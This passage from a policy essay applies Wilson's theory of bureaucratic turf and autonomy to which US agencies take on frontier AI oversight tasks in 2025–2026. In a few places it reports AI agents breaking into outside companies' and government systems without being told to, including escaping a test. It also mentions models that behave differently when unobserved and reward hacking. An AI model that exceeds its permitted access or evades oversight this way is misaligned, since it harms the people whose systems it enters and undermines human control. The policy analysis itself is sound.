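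Zegart also notes that Congress sometimes rewards a failing agency with a larger budget and more staff. If agencies come to expect this, they should fear what Wilson called learned vulnerabilities less than he supposed. But the money usually comes with inquiries and new instructions, so a failure can make an agency both larger and less autonomous.

### The FBI's response to the attacks

After September 2001, politicians pressed the FBI to change its main work. Roberts compares the FBI with the CIA to ask when security agencies can resist such pressure. He argues that agencies gain autonomy from tasks so urgent, secret or forceful that no law can specify them in advance. In his account, the FBI resisted becoming as much of a counterterrorism agency as politicians wanted, out of concern for its long-term responsibilities.

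This is close to a direct test of Wilson, because agreeing would not have endangered the FBI's budget. The staffing figures are consistent with resistance, since the increases were small after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people. Between fiscal 2001 and early 2004, the number of FBI intelligence employees rose from 1,013 to 1,164, or 15%, and the number of language specialists rose from 390 to 411. But these categories exclude the ordinary agents whom the bureau moved from drug cases to terrorism, so the figures understate how much it changed.

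The FBI did take on some terrorism work. Under an agreement that the White House negotiated, it took over some investigations of terrorist finances from a rival, the customs service. FBI agents already knew how to follow money to build a case. The bureau was more reluctant to take on work that would have changed what it meant to be an agent. This roughly fits Wilson's rules, though a sceptic could say that the FBI simply took what it was good at.

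The FBI resisted partly because it lacked capacity, having no means of closing training camps abroad. One agent compared putting it in charge of stopping al Qaeda to telling it, after Pearl Harbor, to "go to Tokyo and arrest the Emperor". The FBI also remained responsible for federal crime, and its leaders may have believed that the country would want those cases solved once the alarm had passed. An agency would behave in much the same way whether it was defending its core mission for the public's sake or its own.

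The CIA's record was more mixed. Roberts finds that the agency used its control of secret information and covert operations to resist a broad consensus for reorganisation. But much of its staff did analysis and administration, and he argues that this variety of work kept it from developing the coherent outlook that a high degree of autonomy requires. His comparison supports Wilson's link between a coherent set of tasks and autonomy. However, it covers only two agencies, and they differ in many other ways, including the FBI's power to arrest people.

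### Europol and Frontex

Comparing two similar agencies can more cleanly isolate the effect of sharing. Busuioc asks why national authorities in Europe cooperated readily with Frontex, the EU's border agency, but resisted Europol, its police agency. Both agencies exist to help national authorities work together on matters that governments regard as central to their sovereignty, and neither can force anyone to cooperate. Busuioc used official documents, earlier research and 21 interviews with people who worked in or with the two agencies, including five current or former directors and deputy directors.

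Governments repeatedly enlarged Europol's mandate and budget, but the national police forces it depended on withheld information from it. They preferred to deal with each other case by case and made little use of joint investigation teams. Europol had about 50 terrorism experts, and its director said in an interview that they were working below capacity. National border guards, by contrast, gave Frontex information, staff and equipment. In an independent evaluation, 70% of those surveyed rated Frontex's risk analysis positively.

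Busuioc attributes the difference to reputation. An agency wants its audiences to believe it does something useful that nobody else can. Police forces earn that belief by fighting crime at home, so handing information to Europol helps a possible competitor and does little for their standing with local people. Border guards found that Frontex helped them do their own job without threatening to replace them. Busuioc also expects agencies to avoid cooperating on matters far from their core work, since it brings them little credit and may create new rivals. This is essentially Wilson's rule about distant tasks.

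The most persuasive evidence is that the border guards became as protective as the police when plans emerged that would have made cooperation with Frontex a threat to the national authorities' standing. Differences between policing and border control can't explain this change, because the border guards were still the same organisations working in the same field.

Even so, the study can't fully separate reputation from other motives. A detective may refuse to share an informant's name with 20 countries because doing so could get the informant killed, whereas a border service that lends a patrol boat risks only losing the boat. Some of the praise for Frontex also came from its own director, who had an interest in saying that its partners were happy.

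The findings support Wilson's warning about joint ventures, but only for partners that could take over the agency's role. They don't settle whether agencies protect their turf to preserve their reputation, as Busuioc holds, or protect their reputation to preserve their autonomy. Either motive would have led an agency head to help Frontex and keep Europol at a distance.

### Cooperation as a source of influence

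Jason Marisam, a law professor, disputes the view that agencies are constantly fighting over turf. In *We Live in an Interagency World* (The Regulatory Review, 2013), he argues that agencies are a source of power for one another. An agency that lacks the expertise for part of its work often asks a more expert agency to do it, which gives the expert agency influence over decisions outside its own jurisdiction.

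Marisam also describes what happens when a new problem falls into the fields of two agencies, A and B. If A gets sole authority, responsibility is clear, but B no longer controls everything in its own field. If they share authority, neither can make the final decision alone, but each keeps some influence over every task related to its purpose. He uses the example to argue that sharing can help a president, who can then steer a whole policy field through the agency that specialises in it.

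Agency B is in much the same position as the invented Bridge Service was when the police were likely to get the whole task. Wilson's advice to be wary of joint ventures assumes that an agency loses nothing by staying out of one, but an agency often does lose something when its field overlaps with a new problem.

An agency that pays another to test a product or inspect a site can keep authority over the result, so this kind of cooperation threatens its autonomy much less than a joint programme does. Marisam's *The Interagency Marketplace* describes how federal agencies routinely trade money, regulatory power and services. He argues that outdated statutes prevent many useful exchanges. If so, the law explains some of what looks like reluctance to cooperate.

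These arguments contradict the claim that agencies always avoid sharing, but they fit the claim that agencies want control, since influence over a neighbour's decisions is a form of control. The neighbour, however, gives up some control of its own. Marisam's account explains best why the expert agency agrees. The agency that asks for help presumably agrees because it would do the job badly alone, or because it chooses the expert and can choose another next time.

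Cooperation between agencies can also weaken political control over them. Zhong (2024), in *A principal-agent analysis of inter-agency cooperation in EU border management*, finds that working together after the 2015 migration crisis gave EU agencies more discretion than the EU's legislature had originally granted, and that they actively sought to cooperate in order to strengthen their standing and their turf. The agencies seem to have accepted closer ties with possible rivals in return for looser political constraints, an exchange that Wilson's six rules don't cover.

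### When sharing threatens autonomy

Sharing seems to threaten an agency most when the partner does the same work and could eventually do all of it. Even a weak competitor is apparently harder to tolerate than a powerful partner that only uses the agency's work. Hoover objected to Army agents in Latin America because they recruited the same kinds of people in the same towns. He had much less trouble with the State Department, even though it had ultimate authority over his service, because it wanted his agents' reports and did not try to run the agents itself.

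A clear boundary reduces the threat. The October 1942 agreement gave military and naval matters to the armed services and everything else to the FBI, and Webb reports that it ended the disputes between the bureau and Army intelligence. Tamm had warned the year before that if two agencies shared the work, borderline cases would make it very hard to establish who was responsible. Boundaries are therefore least useful in a new subject, even though they are most needed there, because nobody yet knows what the borderline cases will be.

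Cooperation also depends on how outsiders judge success. Police forces whose public cares only about local crime get little from a joint European success. Similarly, players in the turf war experiment kept projects to themselves when nearly all of the reward went to whoever got the credit. If each partner answers to a different audience for a different result, both can succeed without taking anything from the other.

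An agency should also be more willing to share when the alternative is exclusion, or when it can leave the arrangement later with its own staff and authority intact. Hoover misjudged this. The 1942 agreement had protected his service from the Army and Navy, but it depended on a president's support, and that protection ended when Truman decided to give the work to someone else.

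## Which frontier AI tasks fit the core missions of defense, commerce, energy and homeland security?

Wilson's rules apply to particular tasks, and "frontier AI risk" is too broad to be one. Congress or the president could give an agency at least eight separate jobs:

1. Testing models for cyber capabilities, which means finding out how well they can break into computers.
2. Testing models for biological and chemical capabilities, such as helping somebody make a dangerous virus.
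3. Testing models for nuclear capabilities, such as helping somebody design a bomb.
4. Protecting model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.
5. Controlling exports of the chips that developers use to train and run models.
6. Defending critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and power grids, against attackers who use AI.
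7. Responding when a developer's own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, enter outside systems.
8. Watching for loss of human control as AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors.

Responding to a developer's agents is a real task. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their agents hacked into other companies' systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack those companies. Loss of control might also have no human culprit, but most security agencies hire and train people to deal with human opponents.

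### What the departments do, and what the president has assigned to them

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows (Eastern Eye, *Trump's AI power move*), so several of the units involved have changed their names. The Defense Department also calls itself the Department of War.

The Defense Department's main unit for these tasks is the National Security Agency. NSA (2026) describes its field as cryptology, which covers spying on foreign communications and protecting American systems. Both jobs involve looking for flaws that would let someone into a computer, so testing whether a model can find such flaws is close to what the agency's staff already do.

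Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the NSA's director decide which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". He must consult other officials but doesn't need their agreement. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, but they can decline because the order creates no compulsory licensing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House had completed the framework by early August. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. The agency executives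 Wilson describes would like this arrangement because it leaves them free of outside review.

More agencies have a claim to protecting model weights. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director jointly responsible for helping willing companies secure their most advanced AI. They can share threat intelligence, help vet staff and improve the security of data centres. The memorandum requires agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", which gives them ample opportunity to compete over turf.

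Commerce has two units that do very different work. One is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose scientists develop measurement methods. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main government contact for testing and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its staff build tests, run them on models and interpret the results.

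CAISSI's formal position is weaker than its expertise would suggest. Executive Order 14409 gives Commerce only a consulting role in the framework for covered models, and the White House memorandum is not addressed to Commerce. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the centre received seventeen tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the commerce secretary made it industry's main contact. Another secretary could reverse that designation. The centre also depends on the companies' consent. NIST has announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new administration's instructions.

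Commerce's other unit, the Bureau of Industry and Security, controls exports under a 2018 law. Its staff decide licence applications and look for violations, so chip exports are part of its ordinary work. In November 2026 the bureau extended its controls to foreign data centres that sell remote use of advanced chips to Chinese companies. But the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which also directed the bureau to issue it. The bureau has legal authority over chip exports but apparently little autonomy in using it. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, the same rule removed an export control on model weights. That control might have given Commerce a part in protecting the weights.

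The relevant parts of the Department of Energy are the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the national laboratories. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia keep American warheads safe and reliable, and others in the NNSA try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Besides helping to protect advanced AI, Energy has to develop AI for national security through its Genesis Mission, a programme for applying AI to science. Neither the executive order nor the public text of the memorandum tells any agency to test commercial models for nuclear capabilities, though the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. The Action Plan recommends that CAISSI lead tests for national security risks, including nuclear ones, with help from agencies that have the expertise. However, a March presentation by NIST (2026) mentions only cyber, chemical and biological testing.

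Within Homeland Security, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns organisations about software flaws, helps them after attacks and can order civilian federal agencies to make repairs. Executive Order 14409 gave it 30 days to issue such orders and to help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools that use AI. But the order puts Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws, and CISA is only one of the agencies Treasury must consult. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027. Agencies prepare their budgets many months ahead, so the timing probably explains the omission.

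No agency is clearly in charge when a developer's agents break into someone else's system. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the passage of the Action Plan that assigns NIST to work on standards for responding to such incidents. Under voluntary guidance from October 2026, companies report to CISA and the police where the law requires it and can also inform CAISSI and the NSA, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The attorney general has orders to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to enter a computer illegally. That order fits an ordinary hacker better than a developer who never intended the break-in, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent.

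### What Wilson's rules predict

The table below applies Wilson's rules to the named units, judging fit by their staff's professions and daily work. An agency should claim a task if it is already the agency's main work, or if it fits well and no stronger rival has a claim to it. It should share a task reluctantly if the task fits at least partly but others have an equal or better claim. It should avoid a task that fits badly or would turn the agency's supporters against it.

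| Task | Defense (NSA) | Commerce (CAISSI and the export bureau) | Energy (NNSA and the laboratories) | Homeland Security (CISA) | Main rivals | Constituency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber testing | good fit: claim | good fit: claim | partial fit: share reluctantly | partial fit: share reluctantly | NSA and CAISSI, against each other | network defenders in favour, developers wary of delay |
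| Biological and chemical testing | poor fit: avoid | good fit: claim | partial fit: share reluctantly | poor fit: avoid | health agencies | mostly in favour |
| Nuclear testing | poor fit: avoid | poor fit: avoid | good fit: claim | poor fit: avoid | none of equal expertise | almost entirely in favour |
| Protecting weights | good fit: share reluctantly | poor fit: avoid | partial fit: share reluctantly | partial fit: share reluctantly | FBI, director of national intelligence | developers want help but not inspection |
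| Chip exports | poor fit: avoid | good fit: claim | poor fit: avoid | poor fit: avoid | Treasury, National Security Council | chip makers against, critics of China in favour |
| Critical infrastructure | partial fit: share reluctantly | poor fit: avoid | partial fit, mainly the power grid: share reluctantly | good fit: claim | Treasury | operators want help but not orders |
| Developers' agents in outside systems | partial fit: share reluctantly | partial fit: share reluctantly | poor fit: avoid | good fit: share reluctantly | FBI | victims in favour, developers afraid of blame |
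| Loss of human control | poor fit: avoid | partial fit: avoid | poor fit: avoid | poor fit: avoid | none | safety campaigners in favour, developers divided |

Growth theorists would expect an agency to accept the task in all 32 cells if it came with enough money. Wilson's rules predict an eager claim in only six. Much of that difference is trivial, since nobody is likely to offer nuclear testing to CISA, for example. The 11 cells marked "share reluctantly" are more useful, because several of these agencies already have a formal share of the work and could embrace it or hold back. The NSA and CAISI should both want cyber testing, so the table predicts that they will compete for it.

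Others could reasonably judge some of these cells differently. The table is also a weaker test than one written before the offers came, because anyone making it in late 2026 already knows something about how the agencies have behaved.

The present assignments can't confirm the table either. The White House has given cyber testing to the NSA, chip exports to the export bureau and much infrastructure defence to CISA, which matches three of the predictions. But a president may give work to whichever agency can do it, so the assignments are weak evidence of what agency heads wanted.

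### Nuclear testing at Energy

Testing a model for nuclear capabilities requires judging whether its answers would really help a person build a bomb. That takes knowledge of weapon design, which almost nobody outside the NNSA's laboratories has. Some of the laboratories' staff already assess how close other countries or terrorists are to a weapon. Judging whether a chatbot would bring them closer is a new version of that work.

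The law also protects Energy from rivals. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about weapon design is secret from the moment somebody creates it, and Energy largely controls who may see it. A CAISI scientist without the right clearance couldn't be told whether a model's answer was correct. CAISI could still manage the relationship with the company and pass the model on, but Energy would keep the work its staff care about. The Defense Department operates the weapons and has many cleared staff, but the warhead designers work for Energy's laboratories.

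Energy would face little opposition from its constituency. The laboratories have strong supporters in Congress, especially from New Mexico and California, and the AI companies have reason to welcome the tests because they can't lawfully collect the secrets needed to run them. Testing also wouldn't expose Energy to much new blame, because if terrorists built a bomb with a model's help, Congress would ask the NNSA why it hadn't prevented this even if it had never tested the model.

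All four of Wilson's conditions therefore favour a claim, and a growth theorist would also expect Energy to accept. But the NNSA spends more than $20 billion a year, and a testing programme would add very little to that, so an executive who cared only about size might not fight for it. One who cared about autonomy would fight hard if another agency tried to set up its own nuclear testing of AI models, because that agency would soon want its own access to weapons secrets. That executive might also ask for the task without waiting for an order.

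### Loss of human control anywhere

Watching for loss of control would be a very different job. Officials would need to know how much of a developer's research its AI systems were doing, whether the systems behaved differently when nobody was checking, and whether people could still stop them. They would need access to a company's internal work long before it had a product to release.

The NSA is good at watching secretive organisations, but its targets are foreign. Its worst scandals, in the 1970s and in 2013, were about collecting Americans' communications. Watching American companies would therefore be close to what Wilson calls a learned vulnerability, even if the companies agreed to it. CISA's staff look for intruders and the flaws that let them in. They would be less useful in a laboratory where the concern was an AI system with permission to use the computers.

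The Energy Department's laboratories have many computing experts and long experience with dangerous technology. But under the White House memorandum, the department must develop AI for national security, partly through partnerships with companies. If it also had to monitor those companies, its leaders would be overseeing firms whose help they needed for other work, and finding that a model was uncontrollable could delay their own projects.

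CAISI is the best fit of the four. Its Agent Security team already studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Its Frontier Assessment team considers how AI capabilities may develop. But companies work with CAISI voluntarily. If it reported that a company ought to halt its research, that company might stop cooperating, and others might follow. CAISI could then lose its cyber and biological testing because it had taken on another task. The commerce secretary, whose department mainly promotes American business, would have even less reason to accept that risk.

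The agency would also get little credit for this task, because when nothing goes wrong, critics can say that nothing was ever going to. If something did go wrong, the agency would have failed at perhaps the most serious task in government. It would be in much the same position as the frightened agency in the earlier example of refusal.

### Does loss of control lack an owner?

On paper, loss of control mostly falls outside these agencies' core missions. Executive Order 14409 selects models only by their cyber capabilities. The White House memorandum requires AI systems that national security agencies adopt for their own use to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. It also calls for research on controllability to serve those agencies' missions. None of CAISSI's six teams focuses mainly on loss of control.

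In September 2026, Trump and several technology companies signed an accord under which independent auditors would help assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The accord leaves this checking to the companies and people they work with rather than to a government department.

In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group under the director of national intelligence that will coordinate the government's approach to AI. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the Force will review how agencies learn about AI break-ins and other failures, and must recommend within 120 days what role the government should play in overseeing AI. None of its four leaders comes from Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The Force could recommend who should be responsible for loss of control of AI, but its published duties don't include monitoring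 AI research.

The NSA, CAISI and CISA have nevertheless taken up part of the subject in their October guidance on developers' agents. It covers what they call control incidents, in which agents take significant actions that their users didn't intend. The NSA gives three examples of the harm such incidents could do, all familiar to cybersecurity specialists: unauthorised network activity, the removal of sensitive data and the compromise of computer systems. NIST is also considering more general guidance on unintended harmful actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

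The gap is therefore smaller than "loss of control" suggests. Agencies will give advice and receive reports after an AI agent has done something like hacking. But no order or memorandum assigns any of them to track how much AI research AI systems are doing, or whether the people in charge still understand that research. Wilson's rules would predict this omission, because such tracking looks least like anything the agencies did before.

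But a simpler explanation is that the president doesn't want anyone to have the job. In National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, President Biden told CAISSI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, to test whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. So Commerce once had part of the job. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum with one of his own in June 2026, and he has called warnings about AI a hoax. The Congressional Research Service also sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

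The change of president explains the lost assignment better than poor fit does, because the same centre could presumably still do the work. But we can't tell from this whether the centre ever wanted the task. Congress hasn't offered any of the four departments money and legal authority to watch for loss of control, so none has had the chance to accept or refuse a funded offer. The gap is consistent with Wilson's claim, but it would probably exist under this president even if every agency head wanted to fill it.

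### Why an agency might want the task after all

Wilson's rules also support the opposite prediction. He advises executives to look for work that no other agency does, and the job of preventing loss of control over AI is mostly unassigned. If the danger turned out to be real, the first agency to take the job would become one of the most important in Washington.

We therefore need to decide beforehand whether fit or sole control should prevail for each agency. Food stamps and Hoover's service in Latin America suggest that when a task fits an agency very badly, fit matters more than sole control. By the same reasoning, the NSA, Energy and CISA should avoid watching for loss of control over AI, even if they wouldn't have to share the job.

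CAISI is harder to predict because its staff already do related work. It also has the most to gain from finding a field of its own, since the NSA now makes the main decisions about cyber testing. The prediction in the table assumes that the task would include telling companies when to stop. CAISI might welcome a milder version in which it only measured and published how much research AI systems were doing. This would suit measurement scientists and be much less likely to drive the companies away, but someone else would still have to decide when companies should stop, which is the hardest part of the job.

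Congress could test these predictions by offering CAISSI money and sole legal authority for the full task. If CAISSI's leaders follow Wilson's advice to seek unclaimed work, we would expect them to welcome the offer, perhaps even ask for it first, and then hire people who study loss of control. If they are more afraid of losing the companies, we would expect them to suggest another agency, ask for a narrower task or spend the money on more cyber testing. At the end of September 2026, none of CAISSI's teams was hiring, but that tells us little about what its leaders want, because they can't hire without money and permission from above.

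## How well does the claim explain what agencies did about frontier AI in 2025 and 2026?

There seems to be no public record of an agency refusing a funded offer of frontier AI work in 2025 or 2026, so the best test of Wilson's claim isn't available. Some agencies may well have refused in private, which would leave few traces. Agencies also had less choice than in most of Wilson's cases, because President Trump assigned much of the work himself. An agency under a direct presidential order can show what it wants only by lobbying beforehand or by how well it does the work afterwards.

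Agencies fought over AI work, shared it and lost it in 2025 and 2026. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials who were probably on one side of the dispute they described, so their accounts of other people's motives deserve some scepticism.

### Commerce's testing centre changes its name

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, the centre now called CAISSI. Its funding stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Orders from above best explain this episode, since the new instructions came five months after a new president took office.

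The centre's daily work changed much less than its name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre kept testing models and doing research much as it had under President Biden. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers often gave it models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This resembles the Army Corps of Engineers after 1969. But it only mildly supports Wilson's view that leaders struggle to change a critical task, because the new administration also wanted somebody to test models.

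An agency can satisfy a president with a new name while changing little else. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Pentagon said existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted" when it renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.

### Agencies that agreed to share testing

The best evidence against Wilson's warning about joint ventures is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 and chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as parts of the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to lend experts and equipment, develop tests together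 and carry out joint risk assessments.

Wilson would expect several of these agencies to hold back. The NSA could test cyber capabilities by itself, and Energy had little to gain from letting a small Commerce unit chair a group that covered nuclear risks. Yet the group survived a change of president, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies.

The members were partly following orders, because a Biden memorandum called for agencies to work together on AI safety, and it formally stayed in force until June 2026. But an agency that resents such an order can send a junior official to the meetings and do nothing else. More agencies probably wouldn't have joined under Trump if the existing members had found the group a threat.

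The group probably didn't threaten most of them, since each brought knowledge that the others lacked. The National Institutes of Health, for example, would not have taken nuclear testing away from the Department of Energy. As with Frontex, agencies seem willing to help a partner that can't replace them. The NSA and CAISI are the exception because both can test cyber capabilities, but Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* (CNN, August 2026) that they also worked together. Their staff may have cooperated happily while more senior people argued about which agency should be in charge.

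This evidence is limited because NIST is the only source for the group's growth, and a count of participants doesn't measure how much they shared. Gold also reports that the White House told CAISI in 2026 to stay out of meetings between agencies. Since CAISI convened the taskforce, the group could hardly have worked normally under that instruction. There seems to be no public account of what it has done since May. If it has stopped meeting, the most likely reason is the White House's instruction, not reluctance among its members.

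### The fight over who tests models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release safely to the public. Testing models for such abilities, previously a job for a few specialists, suddenly became important to the whole administration.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity policy office, proposed a large evaluation centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. MEXC, a website that reposted part of a Washington Post article, says Commerce officials opposed the plan. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes someone who called the dispute a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a third side, aides who favoured the industry, and says Trump dropped a planned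 executive order at the last minute.

Commerce was following Wilson's advice to fight any organisation that tries to take over existing work. Downs would also have predicted a fight, but his explanation is less convincing because CAISI was so small. It had about 30 staff and cost $10 million a year, in a department that spends billions, and an official who cared mainly about size would probably not have fought so hard over it. A growth theorist could reply that CAISI was likely to grow. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to put CAISI into law, told a hearing in July that it would eventually need about $100 million a year, but even that would be a small part of Commerce's budget.

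Expertise is a more serious rival explanation. People at Commerce argued that CAISI had already built a strong evaluation system and hired specialists with advanced degrees. They may have been right, and officials who believe they are best at a job will resist losing it whether or not they care about autonomy. Influence over some of the world's most important companies would also have appealed to a commerce secretary.

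We know less about what the NSA wanted. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). That sounds like an agency claiming work that suits it, though Defense One points out that "access" could mean using the models for the NSA's own purposes as well as testing them. The NSA was already testing Mythos in May, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), but the public push for a bigger intelligence role came from White House officials and members of Congress. The NSA may have asked for the job in private or received it without asking.

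The NSA did act differently from its parent, the Defense Department. The department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop certain limits on military use of its models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software for their weapons and control systems by 1 September. Meanwhile, the NSA had exceptions that let it use Anthropic's Mythos experimentally. An agency that can keep using a supplier its own department is trying to ban has a good deal of autonomy, though somebody senior must have agreed to the exceptions.

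Trump settled the testing dispute mostly in the NSA's favour with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June. The arrangement does not include the proposed centre. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed order with the May draft. The signed order gives Commerce a small role by adding its secretary to the officials who must be consulted. It also cuts the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30, which shortens the companies' wait.

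A wish for autonomy is a good explanation of why Commerce fought, but the president decided the outcome. The earlier table's prediction that the NSA and CAISI would compete shouldn't count as a successful forecast, because newspapers had reported the competition months before.

### Commerce loses control of its centre

Commerce formally kept CAISI, but the White House increasingly decided what it could do. In April, the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had discovered Burns used to work for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

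On 5 May, CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the White House had it delete the announcement a few days later. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the new executive order, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports. Some officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Five months later, CAISI still wasn't publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

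Wilson thought that a supportive constituency helps an agency keep its autonomy. CAISI had one, including OpenAI, which lobbied officials to preserve the centre's powers and called for more funding for it. In June the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, which would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. This support didn't stop the White House from silencing CAISI, because the president's staff could give an order in a day, while CAISI's supporters needed an act of Congress. Some of the support may also have been shallow. Transformer notes that nobody in the government or at the companies has to act on CAISI's findings, and a company has good reason to like a tester that can't block its sales.

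Lack of staff and money probably made CAISI easier to push aside. Britain's AI Security Institute has about three times as many staff and roughly six to eight times the budget. OpenAI's notes on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's notes on Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI could use more resources and that people who can test advanced models earn much more in private companies.

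CAISI also had little influence when the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the model days before, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Parts of the NSA then temporarily lost access to a later version of Mythos because of the dispute. Neither CAISI nor the NSA seems to have chosen this outcome, so the episode is very weak evidence of what either agency wanted.

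Lutnick's own behaviour is harder to reconcile with Wilson, who would expect an executive to keep political superiors out of his agency's work. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited two of them, Kratsios and Cairncross, to help manage CAISI, according to a senior Commerce official cited in a report that CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises. By May, Cairncross's office was proposing a rival centre elsewhere.

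Lutnick may have been making the best of a weak position. The White House was already choosing and removing CAISI's directors, and shared management might have kept the centre inside Commerce. On the modest reading of Wilson, an executive can give up some control to avoid losing more. Lutnick also ran a very large department and may not have much minded who managed 30 people, although some of his officials clearly did.

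The story may make Commerce look more cooperative than it was. It came out in October, when the White House was planning to move three senior people from the centre to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with Commerce, so a Commerce official had an obvious reason to say his department had been cooperative all along. By November, according to ABC News, the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hoped this would bring the centre more prominence and money. If they are right, the centre could grow while losing much of its independence, and its next permanent head would have to decide whether the growth was worth that loss.

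### Treasury takes on cybersecurity work

The June order's clearinghouse for software flaws looks like a bad fit for the Treasury Department, which mostly deals with taxes, government debt, banks and sanctions. The order gave Treasury 30 days to form it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to A&O Shearman. The NSA and CISA know far more about such flaws, and Treasury would probably get much of the blame if the clearinghouse missed an important one.

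An executive following Wilson's rules should have tried to avoid this. Yet Hindustan Times describes the order as a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had argued that security should count for more in judging models. If Bessent also sought the clearinghouse, the episode counts against both Wilson and the growth theorists, since the task came without an obvious increase in budget. The simplest explanation is that Bessent had influence with the president and wanted a say in AI policy. A cabinet secretary can want that for himself without thinking much about his department's size or independence.

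Wilson's defenders could reply that banks are an obvious target for hackers and Treasury already works with them, so the work suits the department better than it first appears. Bessent may also have wanted influence over the policy without wanting the clearinghouse in particular. The number of specialists Treasury assigns to the work should help show whether Wilson's claim holds here, because he would expect the department to neglect an unfamiliar task even if its secretary had welcomed it.

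CISA was in the opposite position. Cyber defence is its main work, but it had few people to spare for testing models. The Brennan Center, a legal research group, describes the agency as "in tatters". The Trump administration had cut its staff by a third, removed nearly all of its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. CISA had also gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. If it contributes little to the tests, the lack of staff will be enough to explain why, so we will learn almost nothing about whether its leaders wanted the work.

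### The response to AI agents that entered other systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that provides AI models and tools. In August, former officials warned that government systems could face similar unintended intrusions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). In late September, OpenAI said that its agents had collected data from the Census Bureau and public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

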